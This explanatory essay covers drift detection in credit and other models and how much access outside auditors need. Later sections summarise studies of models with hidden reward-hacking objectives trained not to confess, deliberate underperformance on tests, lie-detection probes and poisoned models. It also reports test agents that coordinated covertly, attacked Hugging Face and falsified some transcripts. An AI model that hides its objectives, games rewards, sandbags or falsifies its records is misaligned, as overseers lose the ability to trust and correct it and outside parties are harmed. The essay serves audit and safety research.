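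Gama and colleagues measured how much their method helped a model recover from drift. On one artificial dataset whose rule changed abruptly, a neural network finished with an error rate of 35 per cent without the method and 0.2 per cent with it. The simplest of their three learning algorithms gained much less, and did slightly worse with the method than without it on three of the eight artificial datasets. They also predicted price movements in the electricity market of New South Wales. For the last week of data, a decision tree trained on the whole history was wrong 23.5 per cent of the time, against 19.9 per cent for one trained on the cases that the method selected. This is evidence that the method chose useful training data, but it doesn't show that its alarms were correct, because nobody knows when the market drifted. On census data from a single date, where nothing should have drifted,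 the method never raised an alarm.

An auditor who wants only the alarm can ignore the retraining, but has to decide which errors to count. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out that the method misses any drift that leaves the total number of errors unchanged. A lender's model might wrongly approve 40 people and wrongly refuse 10 in one year, then wrongly approve 20 and wrongly refuse 30 in the next. Both years have 50 errors, but the model refuses three times as many good borrowers in the second. The total can also stay the same if the model gets better for one group and worse for another. Running a separate detector for each kind of error in each group would catch these changes, but each detector would have fewer outcomes to work with. Because of the selective labels problem, the lender also never learns which of the people it refused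 would have repaid.

### Adaptive windows

A detector that uses only recent cases needs a window length. A short window reacts to change faster than a long one but gives noisier estimates. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that adjusts the length based on the data. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, recording 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. As new results arrive, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN signals a change and drops the oldest results. Otherwise the window keeps growing.

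In the basic version, the threshold is:

ε = √[(1/2m) × ln(4n/δ)], where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁

δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. Dividing it by n allows for the many possible splits, any of which might show a difference by luck. With these thresholds, Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

With 1,000 older results, 1,000 newer ones and δ at 5 per cent, ADWIN's guarantee requires the two error rates to differ by about 11 percentage points before it signals a change. A refined formula, which accounts for error rates varying less near zero, lowers this threshold to just under 7 points. Both versions would probably miss a rise from 5 to 8 per cent, though the older method would be about to raise an alarm. ADWIN suits large changes at unpredictable times, and it discards outdated results without anyone having to choose when.

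### When a default takes a year to show

Both detectors assume that outcomes arrive soon after predictions. Solozobov puts the delay at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection.

A small lender that makes 100 loans a month takes ten months to make the roughly 1,000 loans needed to trigger the alarm in the example above. If a default takes a year to show, the alarm comes 22 months after the change, when the lender has already made 2,200 loans with an outdated model. A lender that makes 10,000 loans a month reaches 1,000 in about three days, but still has to wait a year for the outcomes and makes more than 120,000 loans before the alarm.

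Counting the outcomes recorded before all the loans have ended gives a distorted answer. Six months after a lender makes 1,000 one-year loans, 30 borrowers may have defaulted while nobody has finished repaying, so every recorded outcome is a default. Comparing loans of the same age is safer. For instance, an auditor can check whether a larger share of borrowers missed a payment in their first three months this spring than last spring. This gives an earlier signal than waiting for the loans to end, but it depends on early missed payments still predicting default as well as they used to.

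*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulated concept drift using a survey about mental health in the technology industry. The model being tested predicted whether someone had sought treatment, and relied heavily on whether they said their mental health interfered with work. The researchers built an artificial population from the survey and halved the strength of the link between those two answers over 20 steps, with 500 new people at each, as if people had started to treat themselves instead of seeking treatment. The model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 70 per cent.

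The inputs did not change, so monitors of the inputs gave no useful signal. One monitor, which raised an alarm if any of the 22 inputs appeared to have shifted far enough, did so at 14 of the 20 steps. But its first alarm came when the link had barely weakened, and its readings didn't follow the decline. With 22 inputs and only 500 people, chance alone was enough to trigger it. Another monitor, which looked for unusual combinations of inputs, never raised an alarm.

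A detector that used outcomes, and raised an alarm when precision had dropped by more than 5 percentage points, did better. At 300 predictions a day, it first raised an alarm after about 10 days if outcomes were immediate, and after about 17 days if they took a week. With a delay of a month or a year, it never raised one. But the simulation covered only about five weeks, so a detector with a month's delay had received outcomes for just the first few steps by the end, and would have raised an alarm in a longer run.

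Lafrance and colleagues propose using such simulations before a model goes into use, to find out how much change the model can tolerate. Their model's precision fell below 0.70 when the link had weakened by about a third (95 per cent interval, 21 to 44 per cent). A developer could then monitor that link closely. The test covers only changes somebody thinks to simulate, and the artificial population may differ from the real one.

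Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They want developers to replace occasional manual checks with formal tests that have known error rates. One such test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance, which separates a harmful change from one that is merely detectable. The test still requires actual outcomes, so they suggest choosing carefully which cases experts should label.

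### Monitoring without outcomes

While they wait for outcomes, many companies monitor inputs and scores. A common measure in finance is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts applicants into bands and compares each band's old share, a, with its new share, b:

PSI = Σ (b − a) × ln(b/a)

If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.42. Many companies treat anything over 0.2 as a significant shift.

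A statistically significant shift isn't necessarily harmful. In Solozobov's loan data, the index for the inputs was above 0.5 in every year from 2009, even before he altered anything. By 2012 all four of his monitors had been triggered, and they stayed that way through 2018, so he could no longer use the combined alarm to distinguish ordinary change from the faults he added. The test was harsh, since few lenders would use a 2008 model for ten years without updating it. But large datasets make almost any difference statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test found a significant shift, but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

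An auditor can go further and estimate the model's accuracy from its own confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, approving an applicant with a score of 0.9 is right with probability 0.9, and refusing an applicant with a score of 0.4 is right with probability 0.6. The estimated accuracy is the average of these probabilities over all current applicants.

If 600 of 1,000 applicants score 0.9 and 400 score 0.4, the model's estimated accuracy is 78 per cent. If next month's split is 400 and 600, the estimate falls to 72 per cent, before anyone has repaid or defaulted. Summing the same probabilities separately over approved and refused applicants gives estimates of the true and false positive rates. This method, called confidence-based performance estimation, requires only that the scores are calibrated, according to Kivimäki (2025).

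Concept drift violates that assumption. If applicants who score 0.9 now repay only 80 per cent of the time, the true accuracy is 68 per cent but the estimate is still 72 per cent. Solozobov (2026) notes in a companion study of payment fraud, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, that such estimates are usually too high when the concept changes. Fraud is especially difficult because criminals try to make their new methods look like ordinary transactions.

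Covariate shift can also make a model's scores less well calibrated. A score of 0.9 may be right on average for a mix of employees and self-employed people but too high for the self-employed alone, so the error grows as their share does. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving more weight to old cases that resemble current ones, recalibrating the scores on the weighted cases, and then averaging as before. In tests on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models, all from US census data, this method gave the best estimates of accuracy and two other measures. But Kivimäki (2025) acknowledged that the estimates are not guaranteed to be right if P(y|x) changes or if the new applicants include kinds of people missing from the old data.

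In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that estimating performance by averaging the model's confidence beat more complex methods in many of their tests on synthetic data, but that the ranking of methods depended heavily on the case.

Sometimes a fault corrupts the records while the population and the model stay the same. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, more of them will probably cancel. If a failed link between two databases makes active customers appear to have listened to nothing, the inputs shift in much the same way, but nobody is more likely to cancel.

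They simulated both problems and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of departing customers the model identified. The first method gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones, which assumes that the population changed. The second matches each current record to an old one and uses the old record's outcome, which assumes that only the records changed. The table shows the average error of each estimate, beside the error from assuming that the score hadn't changed.

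| What changed | Assume no change | Reweight old customers | Match records and keep old outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held and worse than doing nothing when it didn't. When both problems occurred together, doing nothing worked better than either method. Leest and colleagues propose using logs from the company's data systems to identify the fault, then reproducing it on old records with known outcomes. An auditor would need the company's cooperation to do that.

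Outcomes can also mislead an auditor in this example. Customers recorded as having no listening time become less likely to leave, because many of them are actually active. An auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would see what looks like concept drift, and might recommend retraining the model when the company should repair its database.

### When the provider changes the model

An auditor with only query access can't see the current applicants or what happens to them, but can find out whether the model has changed. The auditor stores a fixed set of inputs with the model's predictions and resubmits the inputs every month. If a credit model returns even one different score, something in the system has changed. A random sample of 300 applications will probably reveal an update that alters 1 per cent of the scores. If the interface returns only decisions, most small changes won't show,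 so the auditor should include plenty of applicants near the cut-off.

If the new model's scores differ from the old one's, the auditor needs outcomes for the same cases, or at least a view about which answers are right, to tell whether the new model is better.

Language models are harder to monitor because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model recommended approval in 90 of 100 runs last month and 75 of 100 this month, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 per cent of the time. But an auditor who tracks 200 prompts should expect about one such gap a month even if the model hasn't changed. The auditor therefore needs a stricter threshold or a single test that covers all the prompts.

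A dispute from 2023 shows how easily people can misread a real change in a model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their first draft, its accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 98 to 2 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that merely switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would show the same drop. When the researchers added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent.

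They had also found that the share of GPT-4's computer programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. The critics were right that this didn't show a loss of ability. But the change still mattered to any business whose software passed GPT-4's answers straight to another program, because that software would have stopped working.

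Later researchers have focused on making frequent checks cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests one token at a time and records the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the provider reveals the probabilities. Otherwise the auditor must rely on the model's answers, as fingerprinting methods for detecting substituted models do.

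Concept drift can make a model's answers wrong without changing its fingerprint. If a country elects a new president, a language model that nobody has updated will keep naming the old one. Its answers will still match the stored ones exactly, and people may ask the question the same way as before. The auditor will notice the error only by updating the list of correct answers.

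## Whether query access is enough for an audit

An auditor who can only send queries will notice when a provider changes its model, but not when the world changes around it. In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that limits of this kind make black-box audits inadequate for powerful AI systems. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of those systems had worked almost entirely with queries, plus short published summaries. The argument runs roughly as follows:

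1. A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and will miss rare failures such as hidden triggers.
2. An auditor can't study the parts of a system separately, for example to tell a safe model from an unsafe one with a good filter in front of it.
3. The results depend on the auditor's choice of inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can change the answers to them without fixing the flaw.
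4. Explanations based on queries alone are often wrong about why a model made a decision.
5. Queries give little help to anyone trying to repair a fault.
6. Access to a model's internals, documents and training data helps with these problems, and companies can provide it without letting the model leave their servers.

They conclude that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access, and that auditors should always report what access they had. The first five steps show only that queries have limits, so the case for more access depends on the sixth.

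The evidence for that step comes largely from deliberate attempts to make models fail. An attacker who can see a model's gradients can calculate which small change to an image is most likely to cause an error. Without the gradients, the attacker has to estimate that change by trial and error. Retraining can also uncover abilities that queries don't. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have almost entirely undone that training by retraining the models on a small number of harmful examples. This matters if customers can retrain the model or if somebody leaks it.

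Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. Querying the chatbot can only give the auditor examples in which it doesn't. If the classifiers the auditor tried couldn't predict from the chatbot's internal signals whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers, but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

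### O'Neil's reply

In her mathbabe post, Cathy O'Neil answered the first five points in turn.

| Limit of queries | O'Neil's reply | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor must guess which inputs matter | She uses all the historical data she can get | The meaning of "black box" |
| The auditor can't study parts separately | True, but an audit should establish whether something is wrong, not where | The auditor's job |
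| Results can mislead | The model's reasoning doesn't matter if it consistently passes a good set of tests | Partly a fact: whether those tests predict how the model will behave elsewhere |
| Explanations are unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense | Partly a fact: whether access to internals gives better ones |
| Queries don't help with repairs | True, but an auditor who also does repairs has a conflict of interest | The auditor's job |

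O'Neil accepts that three of the five limits are real but denies that they matter to an auditor. Her answer to the first point supports input access, or outcome access if the records also include what happened to people, rather than queries alone.

The health-cost algorithm she mentions supports her argument. An auditor with only invented patients couldn't have found its bias against Black patients, and inspecting its internals would have shown that it predicted costs accurately. But her method suits systems that have already made many decisions about people. Historical records can't show how a chatbot would respond to a kind of misuse nobody has tried, or reveal a secret trigger nobody has used.

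### The case for queries as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. Other kinds of evidence can raise suspicions, but don't establish how the finished model behaves. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. An auditor who had seen that weighting could have questioned it, but would have needed access to the running system to measure its effects. Queries also let an auditor test a model before release and reuse the same test when the developer changes the model's design, without exposing the company's trade secrets.

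Query access can be both necessary and insufficient, so none of this contradicts Casper and colleagues. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box audits can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. The two groups still disagree about how often auditors need more than query access. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system.

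Whether an audit needs queries depends on the meaning of "black box". The Dutch human rights institute and ProPublica both produced evidence of unequal treatment without sending any queries. Cen and Alur define black-box access as querying a model with inputs of the auditor's choice, but they also count observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives applicants. By that looser definition, ProPublica had black-box access to COMPAS. Cen and Alur also write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the company uses the same model to answer auditors as it uses for everyone else, a problem they list for future work.

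One way to decide how much further access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a hypothesis test. Let g(f) be the amount by which a model f exceeds a legal limit, so f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The law can presume either that the model complies or that it doesn't, and whoever disputes that presumption must produce enough evidence to overturn it.

Whether an auditor has enough access depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the law tolerates a gap in approval rates of 5 percentage points, and the auditor estimates a lender's gap at 8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 14. Because the interval includes values both below and above 5, the lender passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes non-compliance. The lender therefore has a reason to withhold records under the first presumption and to supply them under the second. Cen and Alur point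 out that New York's Local Law 144 calls for statistically significant results without specifying the presumption.

### Trading access for queries and computing

Goyal and colleagues measured how far more queries or computing could make up for less access. They trained neural-network auditors, called probes, on examples with known answers, then tested them on new ones. They repeated this 64 times for every combination of access, number of queries and probe size. The table shows how much each resource helped. The first row gives the fall in the average error of the estimated gap, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two give the rise in AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

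| Audit question | More queries | A larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | 0.04–0.10, with fairly large probes | 0.02–0.10 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Did the developer return the answer to a different input? | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped | About 0.19 in total |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts | 0.13 from the first hidden layer shown, 0.01 or less from each further one |

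The first result is unsurprising, because a gap between average predictions depends only on the predictions. The main difficulty is getting enough predictions, and the probes had between 4 and 100 per estimate.

For the second question, the simulated developer replaced the answer to a query with the model's answer to a similar input from the opposite class. The developer chose an input about which the model was equally confident, so the false answer looked plausible. A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. Even with access to every layer, probes averaged only about 0.69 and so were often wrong. The first layer probably helped because it retains details of the input that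 later layers discard.

The lies came from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers asked each model whether statements were true, sometimes after instructing it to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise classified correctly. Researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instruction. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers, the probe's average AUC was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Extra transcripts therefore made up for most, but not all, of the missing access.

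This success didn't carry over to other kinds of lie. With every layer and all 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new ones. In one new test, models under pressure chose a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on it, no better than guessing. For probes with access to hidden layers, more transcripts tended to make results on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which leaves traces inside the model. If a company advertised an AUC of 0.99 for such a detector, the figure would apply only to lies told on request.

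The simulations differ from real audits in several ways. "Data" here means the number of queries. The researchers drew the inputs for the fairness test from a fixed artificial distribution, so their auditors never had to find out who really applies for a loan. They did not vary access to training data, outcomes, documents or logs, or the freedom to choose each query based on earlier answers. Even with full access to hidden layers, an auditor could not learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. Real auditors also don't have a thousand similar models with known answers on which to train a probe. However, a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are a lower limit on what is possible.

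### Searching for hidden objectives

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to queries did not.

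This result comes from one model and one unsuccessful team, and it doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) say in *AuditBench* that the experiment inspired their method of training models on documents that describe the behaviour the models should learn. If the training data in the experiment described the hidden objective in the same way, a team could have found it by reading the data. They also cite a second 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, in which queries weren't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

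Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They gave each version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with example conversations, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

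With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for a text that the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal signals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One of them, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

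Access to internals may still be useful despite these results. Each agent had chat plus one extra tool, so the experiment compares tools rather than levels of access, and an auditor with full access could use all of them. The agents also often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the internal signals pointed to programming competitions, a topic closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to impossible coding problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions.

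The best query tools also need an interface that, unlike a normal chat window, lets the auditor remove the chat format, write the start of the model's answer, or have the model write the user's next message. No tool helped much on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 per cent, and the best tool beat plain chat by 2.1 percentage points.

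### Queries compared with weights

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, compared the two kinds of access on much smaller models. They trained neural networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In some networks they planted a relationship that no one could infer from medical knowledge, such as a risk that rose only when two unnamed laboratory values were both high. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to describe each network.

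When GPT-6 Astra could run calculations, it described networks as accurately from their predictions alone as it did with their weights. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs with calculations, on networks of every size tested, including 12 runs in which it could see only the predictions. When it had the weights in its prompt but no tools, it recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and found the interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs.

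Liu and Yang also tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find a bias in the training data. They lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home and nobody recorded the deaths. GPT-6 Astra identified this group in all three runs with weights and all three without. On an unbiased network, it wrongly reported a bias in one of three runs with weights and none of three without. A simple script that used only predictions found roughly the same group in under a second, though they had written it knowing what form the bias took. Seeing the weights also helped little in their test with flaws planted in stroke models.

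Repairing the network did require the weights, and GPT-6 Astra was worst at that. Its best attempts removed most of the bias but also shifted the predictions for other patients. This fits Casper and colleagues' view that query access offers little help with repairs.

The experiment used small networks with at most 20 inputs and simple planted patterns, so it is weak evidence about large language models. An auditor can also detect from the weights that something is wrong without finding out what it is. Goworek (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had GPT-6 Astra read the weights of small language models without running any code. Astra picked out a model poisoned during training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

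### Why the results differ

Unlimited queries could in principle reveal every answer a model gives, so when an audit question is only about those answers, seeing the model's internals can save queries but can't reveal anything more. One such question is how much the answers differ between two groups, which a modest sample of queries can estimate well. Another is whether Liu and Yang's network was biased. A systematic search would find the bias, because it affected about 4 per cent of patients and the network had only 11 inputs.

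A language model's hidden objective also shows up in its answers, but there are far more possible inputs to search. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. The auditor needs a clue about which ones to try, which may come from the training data, the model's internal signals or a second model's varied prompts. Which clue works seems to depend on how the model acquired the behaviour, and an auditor usually doesn't know that.

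An auditor can't tell from an answer alone whether it came from the model or was swapped in, because a false "approve" looks exactly like a genuine one. To detect the swap, the auditor needs evidence about the calculation behind the answer or independent knowledge of the right answer.

### Access in practice

Outside investigators sometimes get detailed records without being able to query the model they are investigating. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received more than 70,000 of the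 agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

That is far more than a black-box auditor would see. But Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. The investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance and left out OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, which made the records imperfect evidence.

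OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. OpenAI didn't have to report the incident under California's law on advanced AI, which defines reportable incidents narrowly.

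Companies have since offered more than query access. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements. The next month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the same two companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Working inside a company may therefore let evaluators see a lot but restrict what they can publish. Independent evaluators, who can publish freely, often have only queries. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the evaluators'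 independence and the state of the science.

European Union law gives some auditors a right to access, so they don't need an invitation. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, entitles the authorities that supervise high-risk systems to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data, as far as they need them. For a credit model, those data would normally include who repaid. If the authority can also run the model, it has outcome access. The authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found tests based on the data and documents insufficient. The Act makes looking inside the model a last resort, which is closer to Cen and Alur's position than to Casper and colleagues'.

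Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to a model through a query interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Act gives journalists and academics no equivalent powers. Its duties on companies take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems are among the last. A developer must have a high-risk system assessed before selling it, but Cen and Alur note that in some cases the developer can do the assessment itself.

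The EU's Digital Services Act goes further for the largest online platforms and search engines, which must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. Approved researchers can also request data to study risks to society. Neither right covers a bank's credit model, so a consumer group that suspects the bank of discrimination would still have to rely on queries, volunteers' records or the regulator.
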